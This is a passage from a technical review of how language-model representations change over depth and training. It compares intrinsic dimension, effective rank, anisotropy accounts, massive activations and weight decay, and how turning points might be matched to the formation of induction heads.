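The middle layers also have the highest intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues compared five models of about 7 billion parameters: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector, yet the estimated intrinsic dimensions are in the tens. In four of the models, the dimension starts to rise around layer 6 or 7 and has mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five have a second peak near the output, which is usually smaller than the first but just as high in OLMo.

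The first peak seems to reflect learned processing of text, because untrained models have no peak and the dimension stays low in every layer on shuffled text. Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. In the peak layers, the classifiers got worse at recovering a sentence's length or the words in it, but reached or approached their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and implausible replacements.

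Models whose peak began at an earlier layer also had lower loss (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). Higher peaks went with lower loss too, but the correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each correlation used 15 points, from five models on three corpora. Points from the same model are not independent, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

Mabrok's (2026) preprint, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describes a "universal hourglass pattern" over depth in six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Taken literally, the name describes a profile that is narrow in the middle layers, the reverse of a mid-layer peak. These models are smaller than any that Cheng and colleagues measured, and the mid-layer peak may not extend to models this small.

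So in Pythia 2.8B, the middle layers have both the largest top-direction share and the largest intrinsic dimension. This is possible because one very long axis hardly affects distances between close neighbours. In the cigar-shaped cloud with eigenvalues 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the top direction accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, yet the intrinsic dimension is 5.

### Effective rank and TwoNN on the same checkpoints

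*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) computes both effective rank and TwoNN on checkpoints of two autoregressive models, Pythia 410M and SmolLM2 360M, and an encoder, EuroBERT 210M. It takes the outputs of the MLPs instead of the residual stream and uses a matrix factorisation to express them through 600 "concept" directions. All the statistics describe that reduced space. The table gives the first and last range of training steps for each model.

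| Model and layer | Effective rank, first range | Effective rank, last range | TwoNN, first range | TwoNN, last range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, first | 141.5 | 128.0 | 52.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 410M, middle | 261.4 | 204.4 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 410M, last | 4.4 | 2.2 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| SmolLM2 360M, first | 119.2 | 87.6 | 46.8 | 43.7 |
| SmolLM2 360M, middle | 235.4 | 213.8 | 73.4 | 63.8 |
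| SmolLM2 360M, last | 30.5 | 1.9 | 30.4 | 15.3 |
| EuroBERT 210M, first | 166.7 | 196.9 | 54.6 | 67.5 |
| EuroBERT 210M, middle | 164.0 | 7.2 | 52.1 | 34.1 |
| EuroBERT 210M, last | 210.7 | 119.3 | 60.6 | 45.5 |

Bernas and colleagues write that the intrinsic-dimension estimates stay markedly below the effective rank throughout training. They interpret this gap to mean that the cloud of representations lies on a low-dimensional surface while its variance extends over many linear directions. The table shows the gap in six of its nine rows. Effective rank is below TwoNN at every stage in the last layer of Pythia 410M, and from the second range of steps onwards in SmolLM2's last layer and EuroBERT's middle layer.

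Those three layers resemble the cigar-shaped cloud. In the last layer of Pythia 410M, a single principal direction accounts for at least 70 per cent of the variance in every range, while the middle layer needs more than 100 directions to reach that share. This also differs from the bell shape that Razzhigaev and colleagues found, in which the top direction's share is highest in the middle layers. The difference may come from measuring MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, or from the factorisation.

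Between the first and last ranges, effective rank and TwoNN move in the same direction in all nine rows, but by very different amounts. In EuroBERT's middle layer, effective rank fell by a factor of 23 and TwoNN by a factor of 1.5. Their turning points can also differ. In SmolLM2's middle layer, effective rank peaks between steps 800,000 and 1.28 million, while TwoNN peaks between 1.44 and 1.92 million. In Pythia's middle layer, TwoNN stops falling around step 100,000 and then rises from 62.7 to 68.0, while effective rank declines to the end. A capability that appeared at step 110,000 would therefore be near a turning point in TwoNN but not in effective rank.

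It is unclear which vectors the statistics were computed on. The reported sampling is 100 texts per checkpoint, with activations averaged over the tokens of each text, which would give 100 vectors. Their effective rank could not exceed 100, yet the table has values above 250, so the statistics must come from a larger set of points, possibly the individual tokens or the 600 concept vectors. Until that is clear, the trends within each row are more informative than the absolute values.

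### Why the opening collapse is missing

The studies of intrinsic dimension differ in almost every choice that could affect a curve.

| Study | Model | Estimator | Vectors | Earliest trained checkpoint | Course of intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Bloom, Pythia 2.8B, TinyLlama | TwoNN | positions not stated, averaged over layers | not stated | rises, then falls |
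| Cheng and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Gride, usually the 32nd and 64th neighbours | last token, each layer | step 512 | rises in all layers up to the final step |
| Bernas and colleagues | Pythia 410M | TwoNN | MLP outputs, three layers | step 10,000 | lower at the end than at the start in all three layers |

Much of the disagreement with effective rank comes from missing early checkpoints. Billa found that Pythia's effective rank was lowest between steps 32 and 256, so Cheng and colleagues and Bernas and colleagues started too late to record a collapse in any statistic. A curve of effective rank that began at step 512 would also show only a rise and a fall. If the Pythia curve of Razzhigaev and colleagues starts similarly late, its sharp rise matches the expansion phase, its decline matches the compression phase, and the two accounts largely agree.

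Intrinsic dimension might not collapse even with complete data, because it describes close neighbours, while effective rank describes the whole cloud. In an untrained model, the vector at the last position probably depends mostly on the token there. The cloud would then consist of tight clumps, one per token, scattered in random directions. This scatter gives a high effective rank, but a nearest-neighbour estimate mainly describes the inside of a clump. Early training could pull the clumps towards a few directions, which lowers effective rank, while attention brings in context and raises the dimension within each clump. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why untrained models lack the mid-layer peak. Running TwoNN on the ten public Pythia checkpoints from step 1 to step 512 would test it with little compute.

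Averaging over layers is a weaker explanation. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in intermediate layers as in the last, so an average should still show a collapse. The collapse might look shallower in the average if the layers near the output collapse most, as they did in Billa's models trained on algorithmic tasks.

Token position could also matter, since the last token of a text and the average over its tokens carry different information. Cheng and colleagues partly attribute a disagreement with earlier work to this choice, because that work averaged over tokens and found semantic information in layers where the dimension was falling, not rising. But position cannot explain every conflict. Late in Pythia's training, Li and colleagues found compression while Cheng and colleagues found continued growth, although both used the last token.

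### Whether intrinsic dimension falls late in training

The intrinsic-dimension studies also disagree about the end of training. Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in Pythia 6.9B at steps 512, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000. It grew in every layer, and the mid-layer peak became more pronounced. This conflicts with a late decline, and averaging over layers cannot explain the difference, because the average rises when every layer does.

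A short decline could have occurred between their checkpoints, since the gap from step 64,000 to step 143,000 covers 55 per cent of the run. If the dimension peaked around step 100,000 and then fell but stayed above its value at step 64,000, the five checkpoints would show uninterrupted growth. Model size could also explain the disagreement, since the declines appear in Pythia models of 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters and the growth in one of 6.9 billion.

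The two estimators also work at different scales. TwoNN compares the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues usually compared the distances to the 32nd and 64th, where their estimates were stable. Late in training, vectors that lead to the same next token might form tight groups. The dimension within each group would then shrink while the arrangement of the groups became more complex, so TwoNN's estimate would fall while the larger-scale estimate rose.

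Cheng and colleagues also changed the scale at which they estimated dimension between checkpoints. On two of their three corpora, they used the 4th and 8th neighbours at step 512 and more distant ones later. Noise tends to inflate estimates at finer scales, so the early values were probably too high, which would make the growth look smaller than it was. Computing the dimension at several neighbour ranks for every checkpoint of one Pythia model would show how much of the conflict comes from scale.

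### Token frequency as a cause of anisotropy

Researchers have proposed several causes of anisotropy, but they don't all use the word for the same quantity. Some try to explain why the average cosine between representations is high, which mostly means that their mean lies far from the origin. Others try to explain why the variance around the mean is concentrated in a few directions.

The oldest of these accounts attributes anisotropy to rare tokens. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) traces this account to Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). As in the linear model that Li and colleagues analysed, the loss pulls the unembedding vector of the correct token towards the hidden representation and pushes those of all other tokens away. The vector of a token that is correct once in a million positions is therefore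 pushed away at the other 999,999. If the hidden representations share even a slight common direction, the vectors of rare tokens all drift the opposite way. Moving the hidden representations further from those vectors then reduces the loss, so training strengthens the common direction.

Godey and colleagues report that Biś and colleagues obtained nearly perfect isotropy by subtracting the mean. This confirms that there was a drift. But if Biś and colleagues measured isotropy by the average cosine, the result is little evidence that rare tokens caused the drift, because subtracting the mean brings the average cosine to about 0 for any cloud of vectors.

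To test the account, Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine in four kinds of language model that build their representations from characters or bytes, and so avoid rare subwords at the input. All had high values in at least one layer, and the models that work purely on characters or bytes seemed to have even higher ones. The speech models they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Rare subwords are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but frequency could still contribute, since some bytes are also far more common than others.

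### Self-attention as a cause

Godey and colleagues propose that attention layers themselves tend to make representations anisotropic. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from the others, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. In an untrained block, adding the same vector to every input concentrated these weights on fewer positions, and larger vectors had a stronger effect. The block's outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than its inputs.

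Godey and colleagues then followed queries and keys through the training of MultiBERT, a set of BERT reproductions with public checkpoints. In almost every head, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions, and attention became sharper over the same period. The drift began within the first few steps in one head and after 8 per cent of training in another. Other random seeds gave similar results. They describe their evidence as correlational and acknowledge that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

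The alignment of the two averages cannot sharpen attention by itself. Write the query as q, its average over positions as q̄, the average key as k̄, and the key at position j as k̄ + k′ⱼ. The score for position j is

q · (k̄ + k′ⱼ) = q · k̄ + q · k′ⱼ.

The term q · k̄ adds the same constant to the score of every position j, which does not change the softmax. Alignment between q̄ and k̄ only affects this constant. A long average query can still sharpen attention through q̄ · k′ⱼ, which magnifies differences between keys along the direction of q̄. Since q̄ is common to all queries, this makes every position favour the same few keys.

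The evidence in the same paper also does not fully support the word "inherent". Two transformer-based vision models, ViT and MiT, had a low average cosine, so self-attention does not force hidden representations into a narrow cone. In the middle layer of Pythia 410M, it takes more than 100 directions to cover 70 per cent of the variance, so the variance need not concentrate on a few directions either.

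### The tangent-direction account

Bernas and colleagues connect token frequency with the geometry of curved surfaces. They assume that the vectors in a small region lie near a smooth curved surface, as points on the ground lie on the Earth. If a person walks 1 kilometre, the ground falls about 8 centimetres below the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the Earth at the starting point. After 10 kilometres, it has fallen about 8 metres. Displacement along the plane grows in proportion to the distance walked, while displacement away from it grows with the square of that distance, so nearly all variation close to the starting point is tangential.

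When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for those weights is the error at the layer's output times the input vector, so directions in which the input varies more receive larger updates. Bernas and colleagues argue that the vectors of frequent tokens stay close to their own centres, so almost all their variation is tangential and the updates strengthen the weights along tangent directions. Later layers then depend more on those directions, which makes the next gradients still more tangential. The updates hardly reinforce variation away from the tangent plane, and the cloud of vectors ends up with most of its variance in a few directions.

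To check the premise, they measured how far each token's embedding was from its average position across later checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their averages, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

Their main test covered ten models. From early checkpoints, they took 4 to 12 principal directions of the activations around each chosen token to approximate the tangent plane. They then compared the size of the gradient along these directions with its size along equally many others. Early in training, the gradient was often more than ten times larger along the approximate tangent directions. This ratio later fell, for example from 18.6 to 1.7 in the last layer of EuroBERT 210M. Bernas and colleagues infer that anisotropy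 forms early and then persists. This fits the growth and levelling-off of the top-direction share, although "early" here means the first 30 per cent of training.

However, the test does not depend on curvature. The gradient contains the input vector as a factor, so it will usually be larger along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and the method selects those directions. A flat but elongated cloud would probably give the same result. The derivation also assumes that variance spreads equally over all tangent directions, so it can explain why a cloud stays close to a surface of 10 or 50 dimensions, but not why a single direction accounts for 70 per cent of the variance. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not fully explain why the loss later strengthens some directions more than others.

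### Clusters and isotropy

Anisotropy could also be useful to a model. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that perfect isotropy is incompatible with well-separated clusters. Clustering requires vectors with the same label to be close together and vectors with different labels to be far apart, whereas isotropy, in their derivation, requires all vectors to be far apart. A linear classifier pushes vectors towards clusters, because it scores each label by a dot product and does best when all vectors with the same label collapse to one point. A language model's unembedding matrix is a linear classifier with one label per token, so the argument would apply to the last layer.

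They optimised word and sentence vectors directly on four classification tasks for 1,000 updates each. Clustering improved as isotropy fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. They measured isotropy with IsoScore, which compares the variances along the principal directions. Bernas and colleagues show that a later version of this score is the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

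The conflict arises when there are few labels. If a two-label task collapses each label to a point, the whole cloud lies on one line. But it does not arise in general. Four equally large, tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are perfectly separate, and the variance is 0.5 along both axes, so the cloud is also perfectly isotropic. The derivation misses this case because it equates isotropy with large total distances and leaves out the normalisation that makes the score independent of the cloud's size.

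A language model has many more labels than dimensions. Pythia 2.8B has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and hidden representations with 2,560 coordinates, so clusters for different next tokens could fill every direction. Some tokens are correct far more often than others, so their clusters would be larger and the directions that separate them would carry more of the variance. Token frequency is therefore again a possible cause of uneven variance. Mickus and colleagues caution that their argument covers an idealised linear classifier and not yet deep networks with non-linear layers, and that anisotropy is a more delicate question in a model's inner layers than at its output.

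## Activation norms and outlier channels: growth, peak and decline

The statistics compared so far would stay the same if every hidden representation doubled in length. During training, however, lengths change unevenly. In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream, called channels in this literature, grow to hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. This uneven growth changes effective rank and the top-direction share even when the other coordinates stay the same.

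### Growth over depth and growth over training

"Norm growth" can mean two things. Within one checkpoint, residual stream vectors tend to get longer from block to block. Over training, the vectors at a given block can get longer or shorter.

The norm of the residual stream grows with depth because each layer adds its output to the stream. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, treat these outputs as independent random vectors of length 1. Such vectors are nearly at right angles in high dimensions, so their squared lengths add, and the sum of L outputs has a length of about √L. After 32 blocks with two layers each, the length is about 8, so another output of length 1 turns the stream by only about 7 degrees.

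The residual stream's norm grows faster with depth when layer outputs point partly along the stream. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, expect this early in training, when layer outputs resemble the embedding and the norm can grow almost in proportion to the number of layers. In their experiments, the norm in standard models was up to 120 times that in a redesigned model that controls the norm separately.

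Franke and colleagues plotted the norm of every layer's input while a model with half a billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, and the norms were larger in deeper layers. This is another reason to record each layer separately, because an average would mostly reflect the deepest ones.

### Why the output barely changes while the gradients do

If the embedding and the output of every layer doubled in length, every vector in the residual stream would double too. The predictions would not change, apart from rounding, because each layer normalises its input and the final normalisation would remove the factor of two before the unembedding. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) calls this a normalisation symmetry. Because of it, the loss does not prevent the overall scale of the residual stream from drifting.

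The doubling has to apply to the embedding and every layer's output, however. If only the embedding doubled, later layers would change the stream's direction less, which would alter the predictions. Experiments on trained models also suggest that the stream's length matters little by itself. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, intervened on 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that their behaviour depended on the direction of the variation in the stream, not its magnitude.

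The gradients do depend on length. A small push at right angles to a vector turns it half as far if the vector is twice as long, so the normalised vector changes half as much, and so does the loss. The gradient at the stream therefore halves. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write this as a bound for a normalisation that only rescales the vector:

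‖g_h‖ ≤ ‖γ‖∞ × ‖g_y‖ / rms(h).

Here g_h is the gradient at the stream vector h, g_y is the gradient at the normalisation's output, and ‖γ‖∞ is the largest of the normalisation's learned scale factors. The root mean square, rms(h), is the length of h divided by the square root of its number of coordinates.

This damping matters most at attention sinks, the tokens that receive attention when no earlier token is useful. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so the head still has to put the weight somewhere, usually on the first token, which every later position can see. Each position that attends to the sink also sends gradients back to it. McClendon and colleagues draw on a 2026 account by Chen and colleagues, in which a vector with a large norm at the sink keeps these accumulated gradients small. Massive activations, which are coordinates far larger than the typical one, also mostly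 appear at the sink.

To test the account, McClendon and colleagues removed the largest channels one at a time from a small model and measured the sink's gradient and root mean square. The product of the two stayed nearly constant whichever channel they removed. Removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5 per cent. The damping therefore depends on the length of the whole vector, to which several large channels contribute.

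AdamW rescales gradients, so damping them equally at every token would hardly change the updates. But damping them at one token reduces that token's influence on the weights relative to the others.

### What grows during a run

*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) is an early report of growth in weight norms. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues measured 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters. The norm of all the weights together grew in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, with an almost perfect fit. Weight norms grew faster in later layers. Merrill and colleagues expected the trend to depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule. Larger weight norms also do not always produce larger activation norms.

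Noise alone can produce a square-root curve. Suppose that each step changes a weight by an independent random amount of typical size η, the learning rate. The variance after t steps is η²t, so the typical size of the weight is η√t. Weight decay with coefficient λ also removes a fraction ηλ of the weight at every step. The variance v then follows

v → (1 − ηλ)² v + η²,

which settles at about η/(2λ). The weight norm first grows and then levels off at a value proportional to √(η/λ), although the model has learned nothing.

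Velikanov and colleagues compared real training of a half-billion-parameter model with runs in which AdamW received random numbers in place of gradients, using the same weight decay and learning-rate schedule. The norm of the unembedding matrix followed the same curve in both cases when weight decay was strong, and a similar curve when it was weak. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the equilibrium norm falls to about a third of its previous value, although the weights may not have time to reach the new equilibrium.

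Velikanov and colleagues also trained 12-layer models with widths from 128 to 4,096 and tracked their activations. The norms of the attention and MLP outputs kept growing late in training, which they attribute to drift along the normalisation symmetry. The embedding outputs grew to match, while the next-token logits seemed to level off at the same size in every model, as expected if the growth served no purpose.

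These models had extra learnable multipliers on their weight matrices, which limits how far the result applies to other models. Noise and weight decay bring the matrices to an equilibrium size, but they don't do this for the multipliers. Velikanov and colleagues say that this equilibrium essentially prevents the drift in a standard model. In their own models, a small weight decay on the multipliers suppressed it. The experiment shows that activation norms can grow without a change in the function the model computes, but not that this happens in Pythia or OLMo.

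Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, computed the smallest singular value of the centred residual-stream vectors after each block at eight checkpoints of Pythia 1B. This value is proportional to the vectors' spread in the direction where they vary least. They divided it by the smallest singular value of the input embeddings. The resulting ratio, which does not measure activation norm, rose from about 12 at step 1 to 299 at step 50,000, and was 206 at the end of the run.

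This ratio would double if every vector after a block doubled in length, but also if only the thinnest direction doubled in width, or if the thinnest direction of the embeddings halved. The curve therefore cannot show whether the vectors grew. It also does not depend on the top direction, because stretching the long axis of the cigar-shaped cloud would leave the smallest singular value unchanged. With only eight checkpoints, the real peak could lie well before or after step 50,000.

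### Weight decay and the turnover

The best causal evidence on activation size comes from McClendon and colleagues, who trained their own model instead of using public checkpoints. The model had 51 million parameters, eight blocks and 512 channels. They trained it for 40,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1. The learning rate fell along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. They recorded the sink token's vector on the same 24 sequences throughout training.

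Almost every sizeable channel at the sink rose and then declined, including all 98 in layer 2 and 382 of 398 in layer 5. Larger channels tended to peak later, but this is uncertain because channels that would have peaked after step 40,000 could not be counted.

To find the cause of the decline, McClendon and colleagues continued training several times from a checkpoint near the peak, for 8,000 steps each time. Every run used the same batches in the same order and started with the optimiser's saved running averages. Without weight decay, the median size of the sink token's channels kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent when the learning rate followed its declining schedule. Weight decay therefore caused the decline in this model, and the schedule made it larger.

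The result is limited to the median channel. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off only when the learning rate was constant. The measurements come from the sink token, so the vectors of ordinary tokens may behave differently. The model is also more than a hundred times smaller than a 7B model and was trained only briefly.

McClendon and colleagues also varied the strength of weight decay, using coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The massive activation peaked earlier when decay was stronger, at a step that fitted

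t_peak ≈ a − b ln λ,

so each doubling of the coefficient λ brought the peak forward by about the same number of steps. The correlation was −0.985, though from only four points. The size of the peak was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), which means that four times as much decay halved it. With no decay, no peak appeared before the end of the observation window.

They explain this as a balance. Let w be the weights that write into the massive channel, and let G be the fractional rate at which AdamW's updates would make them grow, before the learning rate is applied. Ignoring terms of order η², the norm of w changes at the rate

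d‖w‖/dt = η (G − λ) ‖w‖.

The weight norm ‖w‖ grows while G, the push on the weights, exceeds the weight decay λ, and it peaks when the two are equal. If G weakens as the weights grow, so that G = c/‖w‖² with c constant, the peak is at ‖w‖ = √(c/λ), which gives the observed scaling. McClendon and colleagues chose this form of G to fit the scaling, so the scaling is not independent evidence for it. This form also implies that ‖w‖ grows as √t while decay is still weak, which matches their measurements.

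However, the noise equilibrium also predicts that the norm scales as λ^(−1/2). In a random walk of independent steps, all the growth comes from the order-η² terms that the balance equation omits. The four-point sweep therefore cannot show whether useful gradient signal or noise maintains the weight norm.

A measurement on Pythia 410M favours the explanation that a gradient signal maintains massive activations. McClendon and colleagues estimated G from gradients averaged over 200 batches of text, dividing each gradient by its typical size as AdamW does. G was above Pythia's decay coefficient of 0.01 for the large channels and near zero for randomly chosen channels. Without the division, G was only about 0.0001 even for the large channels. AdamW's rescaling thus lets a small but consistent gradient maintain a massive activation.

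The decline is harder to explain than the peak. At a decay coefficient of 0.1, the weights that write into the channel kept growing, from a norm of 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation declined. The activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues do not know why. Decay might act through other weights, such as those that compute the inputs to these weights, but the experiments did not test that.

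When McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights behind the massive activation, further training shrank it again with or without weight decay, so weight decay is not the only restraint. They then compared doubling that one channel with enlarging the top 16 channels by enough to raise the sink's root mean square equally. Within 300 steps, training had removed 73 per cent of the excess in the first case and 71 per cent in the second. So training regulates the length of the whole vector, not one special coordinate.

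### Why the ratio and the maximum can move in opposite directions

Studies often report the size of a massive activation as the largest channel divided by the median channel. McClendon and colleagues report that an earlier paper by their group fitted a five-parameter curve to this ratio in 188 layers of the Pythia models, with an average R² of 0.984. The median also changes, so the close fit does not mean that the curve describes the massive activation itself.

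The ratio of the largest channel to the median can rise while the largest channel shrinks, if the median shrinks by a larger proportion. For example, if the largest falls from 400 to 300 and the median from 2 to 1, the ratio rises from 200 to 300. McClendon and colleagues observed this in layer 5 of their model, where the ratio rose throughout the run to about 400, while the massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined.

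In Pythia 410M, the outliers also became more isolated as the other channels shrank. Three channels made up 55 per cent of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 per cent at step 143,000. The total length of the sink's vector peaked and then declined, so the three channels did not grow enough to offset the shrinkage of the others. The top three channels depend on the random seed. Across three runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds, no channel was in the top three more than once.

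### How outliers distort the geometry

If the cigar-shaped cloud with eigenvalues 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1 grows unevenly, its spread might double along the long axis and stay the same in the other four directions. The standard deviation along the long axis would then rise from 4 to 8, and the variance from 16 to 64.

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top-direction variance share | 0.80 | 0.94 |
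| Participation ratio | 1.54 | 1.13 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.18 | 1.36 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Spectral decay exponent, fitted to all five | 1.64 | 2.47 |
| Effective rank without the top direction | 4.00 | 4.00 |

On a training curve, this would look like a compression phase. If the top direction later shrank back, the curve would show an expansion.

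Massive activations have this effect when a sample mixes sink tokens with ordinary ones. Suppose a model has 1,024 independent channels, each with variance 1, and a researcher samples every token of many 512-token texts. One channel has the value D at the first token of each text. These sink tokens make up a fraction p = 1/512 of the sample and add p(1 − p)D² to that channel's variance.

| Value of D | Top direction's share of variance | Effective rank |
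|---|---|---|
| no outlier | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 400 | 23% | 348 |
| 800 | 55% | 45 |

One token in 512 is therefore enough to reduce the effective rank from 1,024 to 348, and doubling the outlier reduces it to 45. Shortening the texts to 128 tokens, with an outlier of 400, quadruples the sinks' share of the sample and gives almost the same result as the last row. Curves computed with different text lengths are thus not comparable if the sample includes the sinks.

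These outliers barely change average cosine similarity, because only about 0.4 per cent of pairs include a sink and cosine similarity ignores vector length. TwoNN weights every point equally, so the sinks contribute only 0.2 per cent of its ratios. They can still break the calculation if every text begins with the same token. The first position attends only to itself, so its vector is then identical in every text, and TwoNN can fail on identical vectors.

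Subtracting the mean removes an outlier only if it is the same in every sampled vector, as when one channel has the same large value at all positions or the sample consists of identical first tokens. Such an outlier shifts the mean but adds no variance. Centring does not remove the outlier from a sample that mixes sinks and ordinary tokens. Small variations in the outlier also remain after centring. If a channel averages 400 and varies by 5 per cent from text to text, its standard deviation is 20 and its variance is 400, compared with a variance of 1 for a typical channel.

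Li and colleagues sample only the last token of each text, which keeps most sinks out of their curves. But punctuation and other delimiters can also be sinks, so if only some texts end in one, the sample still mixes sinks with ordinary tokens. Vectors taken after the final normalisation are safer, because normalisation gives them nearly the same length before its learned scaling.

Outliers can also hide the smallest singular values. Shirodkar and Narayanan estimate that errors in a 32-bit covariance matrix hide any singular value smaller than the largest one multiplied by the square root of the format's precision. If the largest is 100,000, everything below about 35 is lost. They found that the smallest singular value of several models appeared to be zero until they accumulated the covariance in 64 bits. For two models with massive activations, they also had to compute the hidden vectors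 in 32 bits instead of 16.

### Separating optimiser effects from learning

A researcher can use saved checkpoints to recompute the curve without the sink tokens, and then again without the three largest channels. If a turning point disappears when these are left out, it came from the outliers. Removing one channel may not be enough, because several carry the sink together. In Pythia 410M at step 16,000, removing a single channel lowered the average attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, and removing all three lowered it by 0.08. The researcher has to identify the sinks and channels separately in each run, since their positions vary with the seed.

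A second check is to rescale every vector to the same norm before computing the covariance, so that each sink token counts no more than any other token. This also removes real differences in norm between ordinary tokens, so the results with and without rescaling are both worth plotting. Plotting the median norm of the ordinary vectors beside them shows whether a turning point in the geometry coincides with one in the norm.

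The random-gradient run of Velikanov and colleagues offers an easy comparison for weight norms, since it requires only the optimiser's settings and the learning-rate schedule. If the real curve matches the simulated one, there is no need to explain it by what the model learned. The simulation uses no text, so it cannot produce a comparison curve for effective rank.

Comparing runs of different lengths can help show whether a turning point depends on the learning-rate schedule. If two runs use the same cosine schedule stretched to different lengths, a turning point that depends on the schedule should come at about the same fraction of each run, while one that depends on how much text the model has seen should come at about the same number of tokens.

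Repeating McClendon and colleagues' continuation experiment would be more conclusive. It requires a checkpoint from just before the turning point that includes the optimiser's state, because otherwise AdamW's running averages restart from zero, which may itself cause a disturbance. On a Pythia model, one continuation of 8,000 steps would take about 6 per cent of the original run's compute.

Such a continuation should track a behavioural measure as well as the geometry, since weight decay can also affect what the model learns. If effective rank stops falling when decay is off but the model still acquires the skill at the same step, the turning point in effective rank was not a sign of the skill. If both change, the experiment does not show whether decay acted on them separately or through a common cause. Varying the decay coefficient is more informative because it shows whether the turning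 point and the acquisition of the skill shift by the same number of steps.

Another way to test whether massive activations cause effective rank to rise and fall is to change the optimiser. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4B-parameter model that Park and colleagues (2025) trained on a trillion tokens with an alternative to Adam, and that did not develop the usual outliers. If effective rank also rises and falls in such a model, massive activations cannot be the cause.

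## Do turning points coincide with the formation of circuits?

In Pythia, effective rank reaches its minimum and begins to recover, the learning rate peaks, and induction heads appear, all within the first 2 per cent of training. Any two of these events therefore look close together on a plot of the whole run. To connect a turning point with a new circuit, a study has to show that the two are closer together in time than unrelated events would be, and ideally that shifting the timing of one also shifts the other.

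### A test for alignment

The researcher should define both events before looking at the curves. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, use a rule that can serve for both. For a curve f and a fixed distance Δ, the break is the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

The brackets contain the change after t and the change before it, so the rule finds the sharpest upward bend. For example, if a score is 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40 at steps 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000, it rises by 0.02 and then by 0.28, so the bend at step 20,000 is 0.28 − 0.02 = 0.26. A trough in effective rank is also an upward bend, and the rule finds peaks if the sign of the curve is flipped. The rule returns a step for any curve, even a smooth one, so the researcher also needs to ignore bends below a minimum size.

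Researchers date the formation of circuits in several ways. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, show a model a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens followed by a repeat of it. They measure how strongly a head attends, from each token in the repeat, to the token that came next the first time. The head's formation window opens when this score rises above a noise floor of about 0.1 and closes when it reaches 0.4 to 0.5. Xu counts a head as an induction head once its attention to the correct token is at least 50 times a baseline. The two rules can date the same head differently, so a researcher who tries both and reports the closer match is more likely to find a coincidence.

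Checkpoints locate an event only to within an interval. If the turning point lies between checkpoints t₁ and t₂, and the circuit forms between s₁ and s₂, the lag from the turning point to the circuit's formation could be anything from s₁ − t₂ to s₂ − t₁. If that range includes zero, we cannot tell which came first. Comparing both curves at the same checkpoints does not remove this uncertainty, but it keeps a finely sampled curve from making a coarsely sampled one look more precise than it is.

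The test also needs cases in which no circuit formed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia 14M with a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, and found that the scores of the future induction heads rose while those of other heads stayed flat. Whole runs can also serve as controls. Olsson and colleagues plotted each model's per-token losses as a path in two dimensions. The path turned abruptly while induction heads were forming in models with more than one layer, but not in one-layer models, which cannot form these heads. Earlier layers are another control, because a head in layer 4 does not directly change the residual stream in layers 1 to 3. A turning point that appears in those layers at the same step probably has another cause.

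Repeating the run with new random seeds helps most when the circuit forms at a different step each time. If it always forms at the same step, the repeats show that the circuit and the turning point are reproducible, but the two could still be unrelated and follow the same schedule. An intervention that delays the circuit can test whether they are related, because a turning point that depends on the circuit should be delayed too.

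### How often chance produces a match

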